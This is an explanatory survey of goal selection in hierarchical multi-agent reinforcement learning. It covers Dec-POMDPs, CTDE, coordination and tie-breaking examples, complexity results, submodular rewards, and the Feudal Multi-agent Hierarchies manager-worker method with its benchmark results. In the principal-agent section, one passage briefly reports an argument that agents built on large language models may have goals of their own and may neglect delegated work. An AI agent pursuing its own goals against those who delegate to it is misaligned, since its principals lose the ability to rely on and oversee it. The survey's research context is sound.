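# Centralised and decentralised goal selection in hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning

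## Cooperative teams, goals and two-level control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at once in the same surroundings. In the cooperative case they all receive the same reward. For example, a fleet of warehouse robots might share a single score for the orders it ships.

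Hierarchical methods split decisions into two levels. A high-level policy picks a goal, which is an instruction that an agent follows for several steps, such as driving to a particular shelf. A low-level policy picks the action at each step to carry out that goal. With a team, the method must also determine which agent gets which goal. One controller may choose for every agent, or each agent may choose for itself, and some designs fall between these two.

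Suppose a team of three robots starts side by side in a hall, and there are three targets to reach. The team earns a point for every target that exactly one robot reaches. Robots that head for the same target collide, and the team loses points. Who decides which robot goes to which target?

### One reward and several partial views

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-style survey that he revised in September 2026, writes it as a tuple of nine parts:

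⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

I is the set of agents, here the three robots. S is the set of states, each a complete description of the true situation, including the position of every robot and target. Aᵢ is the set of actions open to robot i. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action (the actions of all three robots together). R gives the whole team a single reward for each state and joint action. Oᵢ is the set of observations that robot i might receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations. H is the horizon, the number of steps until the task ends, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Most work uses only one of H and γ.

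A solution is a set of local policies, one per agent, each mapping the agent's own history of actions and observations to its next action. The history matters because no robot observes the state directly. A robot learns little from seeing an empty corridor now, but if it saw a teammate turn north two steps ago, the north target is probably taken.

The number of possible joint policies grows rapidly with the number of robots and time steps. A robot with two actions and two possible observations, acting for three steps, needs an action for each of seven histories (one at the start, two after the first step, four after the second), which makes 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. Three such robots have about 2.1 million joint policies, and a fourth step raises the count to roughly 35 trillion. The finite-horizon problem is NEXP-complete, so solving it takes essentially doubly exponential time in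 the worst case, whereas a single agent that observes the full state can find its best policy in polynomial time. Practical methods therefore aim for good policies rather than provably optimal ones.

### Moving teammates and a single score

The simplest way to train a team is to have each agent run ordinary single-agent learning and treat its teammates as part of the environment. This would be sound if the teammates' policies were fixed, but they are learning too. Suppose robot A learns that going to the north target earns reward, because B and C have been going elsewhere. If B then starts going north, A's estimate becomes wrong even though nothing in the hall has changed. This problem is called non-stationarity, because from one agent's viewpoint the environment seems to change as its teammates learn. It is why independent Q-learning, in which each agent separately estimates the future reward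 from each of its actions, may never converge.

A team can fail to coordinate even when its estimates are accurate. Three robots can cover three targets in six equally good ways, so a robot that consults only its own values finds north, middle and south tied. *Position* (Lee, Sathish and colleagues, 2026), an argument paper about coordination while a system runs, analyses N identical agents choosing among N lanes that each hold one agent. If the agents have identical observations and nothing to tell them apart, the only stable arrangement in which they all behave alike is to choose at random. With three agents, each one then collides with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, and this probability rises towards 63% as the team grows. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that labels solve this static version of the problem (A always goes north). The problem returns when the right assignment depends on something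 that no robot can observe.

The shared reward also makes it hard to work out how much each agent's choice contributed to the team's result, a problem called credit assignment. If A and B collide in the north while C reaches the south target, all three receive the same poor score, and a naive learning rule will discourage C from repeating what it did right. The link between one agent's choice and the shared reward weakens as the team grows, which Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, list among the main obstacles to scaling.

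Value decomposition is one common remedy. VDN (2017) gives each agent its own value function and trains them together so that their sum approximates the value of the team's joint action. Each agent can then pick the action that scores highest on its own function, which also maximises the sum. QMIX (2018) relaxes the sum to any combination in which a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. A sum can represent one fixed assignment, such as A north, B middle, C south, but not the fact that all six assignments are equally good, because it scores A's choice without regard to what B and C choose at that moment. Amato notes the same weakness in QMIX, which should fail where the right action for one agent depends on the simultaneous actions of others.

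### A goal, k steps, then a new goal

A two-level system runs in cycles of k steps. At the start of each cycle, the high-level policy picks a goal for a robot, for example "north target". During the cycle, the low-level policy chooses the motor commands based on that goal and the robot's own observations. The high-level policy may pick the same goal again in the next cycle.

The two levels usually learn from different rewards. The low level often gets an intrinsic reward, one that the designer adds for progress on the goal. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Abstraction*, paid 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 otherwise. The high level learns from the task's own reward, added up over the whole cycle:

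return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Here r₀ to rₖ₋₁ are the rewards that arrive while the goal is in force, and V(sₖ) is the estimated value of the state in which the next goal choice takes place. The factor γᵏ is there because k steps have gone by. With γ = 0.9 and k = 5, suppose the team earns one point at t = 3, nothing at the other steps, and ends the cycle in a state worth 2. The goal's return is 0.9³ × 1 + 0.9⁵ × 2, or about 0.73 + 1.18 = 1.91. That single number is what the high-level policy learns from, as if choosing the goal had been one long action. (In many systems the cycle ends when the goal does, so k varies from one goal to the next and teammates fall out of step.)

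This makes the problem shorter and coarser. With k = 10, a 100-step task contains ten goal choices, each among three targets, instead of 100 choices among motor commands. Tang and colleagues tested this on three grid-world tasks in which two agents carry cans to trash bins and earn a reward only when a can goes in. A flat method, with no goal level, earned almost nothing. The same kind of independent learner with a goal level solved all three tasks and came close to the optimum on two. The worlds were small, and the researchers wrote the list of goals by hand ("move to can 1", "move to trash bin 2"), so the comparison is evidence for good goals as much as for hierarchy. Every agent chose its own goals, so the comparison does not show who should choose them.

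The extra level also adds non-stationarity. While the low-level policy is still learning, the same goal produces different results as training proceeds, so a goal that will later be excellent can look worthless early on. One solution, the basic approach of Lee and colleagues, is to train the low level first, freeze it, and then train the goal selector. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) keeps the division between levels, training the low level by imitation with learned goal labels and using reinforcement learning only to choose goals.

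### From one fiefdom to a team of robots

The idea of one controller setting goals for another goes back to Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. They repeatedly divided a 32-by-32 maze into quarters and put a manager in charge of each region at each scale. A manager orders its sub-manager to move in a compass direction or search the current region, and rewards it for obeying whether or not the order was a good one. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, summarises the principle as each level setting a goal for the level below and leaving it to choose the method.

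The feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many moves learning which orders were impossible, but it then found its way through the maze much faster. Dayan and Hinton had done little tuning and advised caution in interpreting the learning curves. Only one sub-manager was active at each level, so the whole hierarchy controlled a single agent rather than a team. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which revived the scheme with deep learning, also used a single agent. It relaxed the original rule by letting the worker learn from the task's reward as well as the manager's.

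The extension to teams came from a different line of research. In *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh (2001) gave every agent the same hand-made breakdown of a task into subtasks. Agents took account of one another only at the top level, where each knew which subtask every teammate was on but not the teammate's individual movements.

*Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, 2004) applies the same approach to two robots, two trash cans and one dump. The problem has 1,116 states for one robot alone and about 240,000 for a flat method that tracks both. In the hierarchical algorithm, each robot stores only its own local state and its teammates' current subtasks. It learns, for example, the value of emptying can 1 while the other robot empties can 2. The robots learned to take one can each. In a larger simulation,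 with four automated guided vehicles moving loads around a factory, the method beat standard industrial rules such as "nearest station first". A journal version, *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar, 2006), followed.

The 2004 report acknowledged that the agents miss any coordination they need below the top level, that ignoring teammates' local states generally lowers quality, and that the basic algorithm assumes free communication. With three robots and three targets, each robot would hold 27 values for every local state, its own three options times the nine combinations of its teammates' targets. Each robot picks its own goal, but only after the others report what they are doing, so goal selection is neither central nor fully independent.

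### Training together, choosing apart

"Centralised" can describe either how a system is trained or how it runs after training, and people often confuse the two. Training is centralised if the learning algorithm uses information about the whole team. Goal selection at run time is centralised if one controller chooses every agent's goals, and decentralised if each agent chooses its own using only what it knows.

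The most popular combination is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). Training can use any available information about the whole team, often from a simulator, but each agent later acts on its own observations. VDN and QMIX work this way because they need the sum or the mixing function only for training. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when economists studying teams derived one plan for a group and gave each member a part of it. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE and finds the label applied to methods that do not clearly fit it. The Multi-Agent Transformer (2022), for example, is often described as a CTDE method, but it cannot run without central information because it picks actions one agent at a time, basing each on every agent's observations and the actions already picked.

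For goals, the two questions yield three main families. Tang and colleagues built one architecture that fits each.

| Family | What training draws on | Who picks goals at run time | Three robots, three targets | Example from Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller at run time | Usually the whole team's information | One controller, or agents that pool their information centrally | A dispatcher sends A north, B to the middle, C south | h-Comm: each agent's goal choice takes in the averaged internal signals of its teammates |
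| CTDE selection | The whole team's information | Each agent, from its own history | The robots practise under a common scorer, then each heads off on its own judgement | h-Qmix: a QMIX-style mixer joins the agents' goal values during training only |
| Fully independent selection | Each agent's own history and the shared reward | Each agent, from its own history | Each robot learns alone and picks alone | h-IL: every agent runs its own two-level learner |

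The top row includes the word "usually" because Ahilan and Dayan trained each agent on local information only, but still had a manager set the workers' goals at run time. Choosing goals centrally therefore does not require central training, but it does require information to reach the chooser while the system runs. COPA (2021) also requires this, since its coach observes the full state and sends each agent a message every few steps.

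Central training does not guarantee better results than independent training. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, actor-critic learners with one critic (a learned scorer of the policy) that uses the whole team's information are equivalent in theory to those with a separate critic for each agent. In practice they often perform alike, and the central critic sometimes does worse. When an experiment compares a central method with a decentralised one, the two may differ in training, in how choices are made at run time, or in both, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing which.

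Lee and colleagues make the degree of central control at run time adjustable. A coordinator observes the team's overall state and sends each agent a goal, role or similar signal every k steps, while the agents choose their own actions in between. A smaller k means more frequent reassignment. As k grows without limit, the coordinator acts only once, at the start, and the system becomes CTDE with an opening assignment. Without that assignment, it is plain CTDE. Even at k = 1, control is not fully central, because the agents still choose their own movements.

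## What a single decision-maker can gain, and when it gains nothing

In principle, a controller that picks goals for the whole team never does worse than agents that pick their own, because it could give each agent the goal that agent would have picked. Its advantage depends on the task, and for some tasks it has none. A case with one job and two agents is small enough to work out exactly.

### One job, two agents

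Each of two agents has a skill of 0.2 or 0.8, drawn independently with equal probability. Each agent either goes to the job or stays put. The team earns the highest skill among the agents that go, minus a penalty p if both go, because they get in each other's way. If neither goes, the team earns 0.

A controller that sees both skills sends the better agent alone. It earns 0.8 unless both agents are weak, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.65. This average doesn't depend on p, because the controller never sends both agents.

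Now suppose each agent sees only its own skill. It has four possible rules: always go, never go, go only if its skill is 0.8, or go only if its skill is 0.2. That makes 16 pairs of rules, and for any p the best pair is one of the three in this table.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes | Goes only with skill 0.8 | 0.65 − p/2 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
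| Goes only with skill 0.8 | Goes only with skill 0.8 | 0.60 − p/4 | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.350 |
| Always goes | Never goes | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Controller that sees both skills | | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

For the middle pair, for example, both agents are strong a quarter of the time, and then they collide and earn 0.8 − p. Half the time exactly one is strong, and that agent goes alone and earns 0.8. The rest of the time neither goes and they earn nothing. The average is therefore ¼(0.8 − p) + ½ × 0.8 = 0.60 − p/4.

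With p = 1, the agents do best when agent 1 always goes, which earns 0.50. Agent 2 stays home even when it is the stronger one, because collisions would lose more than its skill would gain. The gap to the controller is 0.15, or 23% of what the controller earns. At p = 0 there is no gap, since both agents can go every time. As the penalty p increases from 0, the gap is p/2 up to p = 0.2, then 0.05 + p/4 up to p = 0.4. It then stays at 0.15 because the agents no longer collide.

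The gap can be much wider in a larger team. Suppose each of ten agents has skill 1 one time in ten and skill 0 otherwise, and the team incurs a penalty of 10 whenever more than one goes. A controller that sees every agent's skill earns a point whenever anyone is skilled, which is 65% of the time. When agents see only their own skill, the expected penalty from ever letting a second agent go outweighs the expected gain, so only one agent goes and the team averages 0.10.

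### Missing information

The difference between the controller and the separate agents comes down to the order of two operations:

controller: E[ max over u of R(c, u) ]

separate agents: max over δ₁, δ₂ of E[ R(c, δ₁(c₁), δ₂(c₂)) ]

Here c is the pair of skills, u the pair of choices, R the team's reward, E the average over skills, and δ₁ and δ₂ the agents' rules. The controller chooses after seeing c. The agents fix their rules beforehand, and each rule can depend on only one of the two skills.

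This gap closes if agent 2 sends agent 1 a single bit indicating whether agent 2 is strong or weak. Agent 2 then goes only if it is strong, and agent 1 goes only if agent 2 is weak. When agent 2 is strong, the team earns 0.8. When agent 2 is weak, agent 1, which is at least as skilled, goes alone. The average is 0.65, the same as the controller's, and each agent still chooses its own goal.

The gap also vanishes if the skills never change. If agent 1 always has 0.8 and agent 2 always has 0.2, a controller would always send agent 1, and the agents can learn to do the same by trial and error. *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced COPA, uses this contrast to argue for a coach. It argues that agents in a fixed team can gradually learn the best strategy without knowing each other's skills. When agents join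 and leave, information about the change has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, which takes as many steps as there are links between the two agents farthest apart in the network. A coach that sees everything avoids this delay.

Their illustration is close to the example above, but its formula has a mistake. The reward is R = max(c·u) + 1 − Σu, where u is 1 for an agent that goes and 0 for one that stays. If one agent goes, the reward is its skill, and if two go, it is the higher skill minus 1, which is the case p = 1. But if nobody goes, the formula as printed gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Idling is then best whenever every skill is below 1, and a team can idle without a coach. The surrounding text describes the reward as the skill of whoever does the job, so an idle team should presumably get 0. With that correction, the argument holds.

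### Choosing among equally good plans

Suppose instead that both agents see both skills but have no agreed way to break a tie. When the skills differ, the stronger agent goes. Half the time the skills are equal, and either agent going alone is equally good. Like the identical agents choosing lanes in the previous section, the two can then only choose at random, independently of each other. The best probability of going is c/(c + p), where c is their common skill, and the team earns c²/(c + p) on average. With p = 1, that is 0.36 when both are strong and 0.03 when both are weak, instead of the 0.8 and 0.2 a single agent would earn. Over all cases, the team averages 0.497.

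Agents that know everything but cannot break ties do slightly worse than agents that know only their own skill and have agreed that agent 1 always goes. With the added rule "if the skills are equal, agent 1 goes", the fully informed agents' average rises to 0.65, the same as the controller's.

Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection. An equilibrium is a joint plan that no agent can improve by changing its own part alone, and a team with one shared reward can have several that are equally good. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (Boutilier, 1996) surveys ways for such a team to settle on one. A designer can impose a convention, or "social law", such as the tie-break above, or the agents can learn one. The paper focuses on breaking the problem up so that agents can learn or be given a convention separately for each state.

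*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives a precise test for when agents that learn on their own have trouble coordinating. This happens when there are at least two optimal equilibria and they are incompatible, meaning that the team does worse if one agent plays its part of one while the others play their parts of another. In the paper's version of the penalty game, a standard example, a pair earns 10 if both agents choose a or both choose c, and k if one chooses a and the other chooses c. If k is below 10, a and c look equally good to each agent, but only two of the four combinations are optimal. If k is 10, all four are optimal and the agents have nothing to coordinate.

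Matignon and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which there is only one best plan but learning steers agents away from it. In the climbing game, two agents receive a reward of 11 if both choose a, but −30 if one chooses a and the other b. Against a teammate that still picks among its three actions at random, a averages about −6.3, while c never gives less than 0. Each agent therefore learns to avoid a, although a is the right choice once both commit to it. The problem persists with exploration, because in a team of ten where each agent tries a random action 5% of the time, at least one agent is exploring on 40% of steps. A learner that evaluates joint choices avoids this problem because it compares the reward of 11 directly with the other outcomes.

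A convention adds no overhead at run time, which makes it a strong alternative to a controller when the agents share the same view. It can fail when their views differ. Suppose the more skilled agent should go, with ties going to agent 1. If agent 1 reads the skills as 0.8 and 0.8 while agent 2 reads them as 0.2 and 0.8, both follow the rule and both go. A controller acts on a single reading, so it may send the weaker agent if that reading is wrong, but it will not send both.

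### How hard it is to find the best separate rules

Sixteen pairs of rules are easy to check by hand, but the general problem is NEXP-complete. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proves this for as few as two agents, when the task has fewer steps than the world has states. NEXP is the class of problems that a machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed right, and "complete" means as hard as anything in the class. For a single controller that sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Solving it takes memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, but probably still takes exponential time.

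The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for a team. The puzzle is to decide whether a large square board can be covered with tiles of given types, when only certain types may sit side by side or one above the other. In the simpler version, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman presented in 2000, the environment picks two squares at random and gives each agent the position of one of them, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The team loses a point if the answers conflict, for example if the two squares are neighbours and the tiles do not fit together.

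Neither agent knows which square the other received. They can be sure of never losing only if their rules contain the same correct tiling of the whole board, so finding a perfect pair of rules means solving the puzzle. A board 1,024 squares wide has over a million squares, but the task that encodes it takes only about 40 steps. A controller that saw both positions would have a much easier problem, because it would only need to name two tiles that fit each other.

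The 2002 paper showed that the problem is just as hard when the two agents' observations together reveal the entire state. A controller that received both observations would face an ordinary decision problem, which can be solved in polynomial time, so the extra difficulty comes entirely from dividing the information between the agents.

This result concerns only the work of computing the best rules, which a designer does in advance with a complete model of the task. It does not cover the work of following those rules, or measure how much reward separate agents give up. If a correct tiling exists, the two agents in the tile task lose no reward, and neither does a controller, so the only difficulty is finding the tiling.

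The result describes the worst case, and some kinds of team are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) showed that the problem drops to NP-complete if no agent's actions affect another's movements or observations, and the observations together reveal the state. In NP-complete problems a proposed answer is quick to check, though finding one may be slow. If such a team also has a single shared goal state and every action costs the same, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Adding goal states without the independence leaves the problem NEXP-complete. In the general problem, finding a plan guaranteed to be near-optimal is no easier than finding an optimal one.

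The theorem also does not show that a controller needs little communication or computation. The comparison assumes that the controller receives every observation at every step, and the number of joint goals grows quickly with the number of agents, as a later section explains. If agents pool information only occasionally, they lose much of the advantage. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier exact method for agents that share what they know every K steps, in which the number of states to consider grows doubly exponentially with K.

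### Rewards that guarantee at least half

For one common kind of team reward, separate choices come with a guarantee. Suppose the team earns a point for each target that at least one robot watches. Another robot never lowers the score, and it adds less when more robots are already in place, because some of its targets are already covered. A reward with both properties is monotone and submodular. In symbols, if A is a smaller set of robot–goal pairs contained in a larger set B, then adding a pair x gives

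f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B)

Goal selection often has this form. For example, *Learning Multi-Agent Coordination for Enhancing Target Coverage in Directional Sensor Networks* (Xu, Zhong and Wang, 2020) rewards a team of cameras with the share of moving targets it covers, or gives a small penalty if it covers none.

The simplest procedure is greedy. The robots choose in turn, and each picks the goal that adds most to what the earlier robots will cover. Suppose the east zone holds 11 targets and the west zone holds 10. Robot 1 can reach either zone, but robot 2 can reach only the east. Robot 1 chooses first and takes the east, which leaves robot 2 with nothing to add. The greedy plan covers 11 targets, which is 52% of the 21 the robots could cover if robot 1 went west and robot 2 went east.

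Greedy selection always achieves at least half the value of the best plan. If the best plan's choices were added to the greedy ones, submodularity means each would add at most what it would have added on that robot's turn, when the robot picked something at least as good. The additions together are therefore worth no more than the greedy total, so the best plan is worth at most twice the greedy total. The order in which the robots choose can still change the result. If robot 2 had chosen first, the team would have reached 21.

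Robots that keep revising their own choices until no single change helps have the same guarantee of at least half the best possible total. *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (Vetta, 2002) proved this for utility games, in which each player's payoff is at least what it adds to the total and the payoffs add up to no more than the total. A team can get stuck at exactly half. Suppose the north and south zones hold ten targets each. Robot 1 can watch all ten in the north or five in the south, and robot 2 can watch all ten in the south or five in the north. If each robot is at its worse post, they cover ten targets. If robot 1 alone moves north, it covers ten, but five of those were already robot 2's, so the total is still ten. The same is true if robot 2 alone moves south. They reach 20 only if both move, which a controller can order.

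Robots choosing at random do fairly well here. Three robots that each pick one of three targets at random reach 19/9, or about 2.1, different targets on average. That is 70% of the best result, and the share falls towards 63% as the numbers of robots and targets grow together. In the previous section's task, a target scored only if exactly one robot reached it. Under that rule, random choices score 4/3 on average, or 44% of the best result, before any penalty for collisions.

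Greedy choice is guaranteed more than half of the best result when the robots overlap less. Curvature, a number c between 0 and 1, measures this overlap. Greedy choice keeps at least 1/(1 + c) of the best result, which is all of it at c = 0, where contributions simply add up, and half at c = 1. *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (2025) points out that each agent must know what all the earlier ones chose. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) proves that robots bidding for tasks match a central greedy planner if all the unassigned robots see the same list of settled assignments and only the single best bid is accepted in each round. Both procedures work without a controller, but the robots need nearly all the information that a controller would need.

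Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, move most of that coordination into planning. Their method plans a whole policy for agent 1 as if it were alone, then one for agent 2 that adds as much reward as possible given agent 1's behaviour, and so on through the team. During execution, each agent acts only on its own state. With a reward of this kind, the team still earns at least half of what the best possible controller that sees every agent would earn, apart from a sampling error that more simulated runs can shrink. This guarantee rests on the substantial assumptions that the agents start from known positions and that none of them affects how another moves. Chen and colleagues' example is a group of drones that count the distinct objects in view.

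This goal-selection problem is NP-hard even for a single decision by a planner that knows everything. A controller for a large team may therefore have to choose goals greedily, which gives it no better guarantee than agents choosing in turn. More elaborate algorithms guarantee 63% of the optimal value but need much more computation.

Learned policies can come close to that kind of controller in practice. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation*, train each agent on its difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score without that agent's choice, so an agent that duplicates a teammate's view gets zero. In a simulated tracking task, where agents sensed targets within 10 metres and exchanged messages within 25, the total score was comparable to that of a central greedy planner. Policies trained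 with up to 12 agents and targets also worked with up to 48. The planner looks only one step ahead, so the comparison does not show how far either method is from the best possible result. The proof of the one-half guarantee covers a simplified version that adjusts the agents' choices at a known state, not the neural networks in the experiments.

None of these guarantees holds if the reward can fall when another agent joins in. In the job example with p = 1, they fail even with full information. Suppose agent 1 has skill 0.2, agent 2 has skill 0.8, and agent 1 chooses first. Going adds 0.2, so agent 1 goes. If agent 2 joined, the team would earn 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so agent 2 stays out. If agent 1 then withdrew on its own, the team would earn nothing, so neither agent changes its choice. This equilibrium is worth 0.2, a quarter of what a controller would get by sending agent 2 alone.

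## Feudal managers: goals that define the worker's reward

Good goals help only if the workers pursue them. Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies (FMH), Ahilan and Dayan's 2019 system, therefore bases each worker's reward on the goal its manager sets. A robot sent to a northern target gets more reward the closer it moves to that target, whether or not the target was a good choice. Only the manager's reward depends on how well the team does its task.

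### A message that becomes a reward

The agents in FMH form a tree with the top manager at the root. Each worker reports to one manager, and in a deeper tree a worker could set goals for others below it. All the experiments use two levels. Ahilan and Dayan would also allow a worker to have several managers, but they rule out loops, because agents that set each other's rewards could create a runaway feedback cycle.

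The manager sends each worker a message from a short list, and a fixed table turns each message into a reward function. In the hall with three targets, each message would correspond to one target, and a robot's reward would be minus its distance to that target. Suppose the manager sends robot A north when the team needs it in the south. If A ends up 1 metre from the north target and 6 metres from the south one, A's reward is −1, while the manager's reward reflects the 6-metre distance.

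The robot can work out this reward itself, since it observes both the message and its own distance to each target. The manager does not need to watch the robot or send it scores.

Because the agents do not share one reward, the formal model is a partially observable Markov game rather than a Dec-POMDP. Each agent has its own reward function, which can depend on every agent's actions, including the manager's message. The workers' interests may therefore conflict, and the designer hopes that the overall behaviour looks cooperative when judged by the team's task.

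Ahilan and Dayan assigned the positions by hand. An agent that observes what matters for the whole task becomes the manager, and agents that see less but can move become workers.

### Breaking a tie by changing one reward

The paper's supplement uses a small game to show how this solves the coordination problem from the previous section. Players X and Y each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The plans (A, B) and (B, A) are equally good, so if the players cannot break the tie, each picks at random and earns 0.5 on average.

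X is now the manager. Before the agents choose their actions, X sends a goal that rewards Y with 1 for playing A and 0 for playing B. X's own reward does not change. Each cell lists X's reward first, then Y's.

| | Y plays A | Y plays B |
|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| X plays B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Y now does better by playing A, whatever X does. X can predict this and plays B, so both earn 1. The opposite goal leads Y to play B and X to play A. With N players, the manager needs to send N − 1 goals.

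When X plays A and Y plays B, the original task gives a reward of 1, but Y gets nothing because it did not follow its goal. Hiding the task reward from Y makes it predictable. A fixed convention, such as "Y always plays A", would solve this game just as well.

### The manager as an employer

Economists call this kind of delegation a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a company's owner, relies on an agent, such as a hired manager, whose interests may differ from the principal's. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. In adverse selection, the agent knows something about itself, such as its skill, that the principal cannot observe before delegating. In moral hazard, the principal cannot observe what the agent does afterwards, so the agent can neglect the job.

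FMH mostly avoids moral hazard by design. In its main experiment the manager cannot see the worker at all, but the worker gains nothing by neglecting the goal because its reward comes entirely from the goal. A human employer, by contrast, can only add payments to preferences that the employee already has. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies that harder setting, in which actions cost the agent something and the principal learns to offer contracts, or payments that depend on observable outcomes. The 2026 paper argues that designers of earlier multi-agent learning systems could largely ignore such conflicts because they assumed aligned objectives, but that this assumption is unsafe for agents built on large language models, which may have goals of their own.

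FMH workers do have one private interest, which is avoiding collisions. In the experiment with several workers and large bodies, the agents involved in a collision lose 1 point, while the manager loses nothing. The manager can therefore send two workers along crossing paths without a penalty, and a worker may stop short of its target to avoid a collision. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that principal-agent theory could help designers divide rewards in cases like this.

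### Workers first, then the manager

Each agent in FMH learns with deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a single-agent algorithm. One neural network, the actor, picks actions, and another, the critic, estimates their discounted future reward. Training uses past experience stored in a replay buffer to shift the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Each agent's critic uses only that agent's own observations, actions and rewards, so training is fully decentralised.

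For the first 10,000 training episodes, only the workers learn. The untrained manager rates all goals about equally, so it assigns them roughly evenly and the workers practise every goal. After that, the manager and workers both learn.

This order addresses the non-stationarity between levels described in the first section. Without it, the manager might stop setting the goals that take longest to learn before any worker could reach them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem across levels, in which a bad outcome could be due to a poor goal or to a worker's failure to reach the goal. Once the workers are competent, the goal is usually the cause of a bad outcome.

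Workers can learn from a manager that chooses poor goals because their reward depends only on how close they get to the goal they were given. Under a shared reward, a listener that correctly follows a wrong message scores poorly and learns to ignore the message. Stored experience also stays useful for longer. A record that pairs the goal "north" with a reward for approaching north is still valid training data after the manager changes when it sends that goal.

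The procedure also repeats each goal for several steps, because an untrained manager would otherwise jump between goals. In the main experiment, an episode lasts 25 steps and the manager keeps each goal for eight. The discount factor is 0.75, so the first eight steps account for 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, of the weight in a worker's discounted reward, compared with 25% for a single step. If the goal changed at random at every step, the worker could do little better than stay near the middle of the landmarks.

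There is some theoretical support for learning at two levels at once. Carvalho, Melo and Santos proved that Q-learning converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy (Carvalho, *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning*, AIhub, 2024). The upper level's environment settles as the lower level does, and Q-learning still works in an environment that changes but eventually settles. The proof concerns a single agent that sets goals for a copy of itself, so it does not cover several workers or the DDPG learners in FMH.

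### Guiding listeners to coloured landmarks

The main test is Cooperative Communication, a simulated task that predates FMH. A speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but cannot see the listener or move. The listener sees how far it is from each landmark but does not know which one is the target. The task reward is minus the listener's distance from the target.

FMH makes the speaker the manager and the listener the worker. Ahilan and Dayan compared it with two flat methods that use the shared reward. One is DDPG with decentralised training. The other is MADDPG (2017), a CTDE method in which each agent's critic sees all agents' observations and actions during training. The speaker can send messages in all three systems, but in the flat ones the agents have to learn what the messages mean.

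With several listeners, each has its own target and the speaker sends each one a separate message. The score is an average over listeners, and higher (closer to zero) is better. The last column shows the score of an agent that ignores the speaker and moves to the centre of the landmarks.

| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Moving to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
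| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

On the smallest version, MADDPG scores the same as FMH and settles sooner, after 24,000 episodes compared with 56,000. As the number of landmarks or listeners grows, the flat methods score worse than FMH. With ten listeners, both flat methods do worse than moving to the centre, while FMH scores −8.96, although it was still improving when training stopped at 100,000 episodes.

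Credit assignment is a likely reason. With ten listeners and an averaged reward, a listener that gets one metre closer to its target raises the shared score by only 0.1, and the other nine listeners' movements change that score too. In FMH, the listener's own reward rises by 1. But the manager still receives a single average reward for ten simultaneous choices, which may partly explain why FMH's score also drops between five listeners and ten.

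The comparison is not perfectly even. The identical listeners in FMH and DDPG shared one network, while those in MADDPG did not, and the MADDPG result with ten listeners comes from three training runs instead of ten. Ahilan and Dayan found that sharing made no difference to FMH with three listeners. Sharing also cannot explain the gap at 12 landmarks, where there is only one listener.

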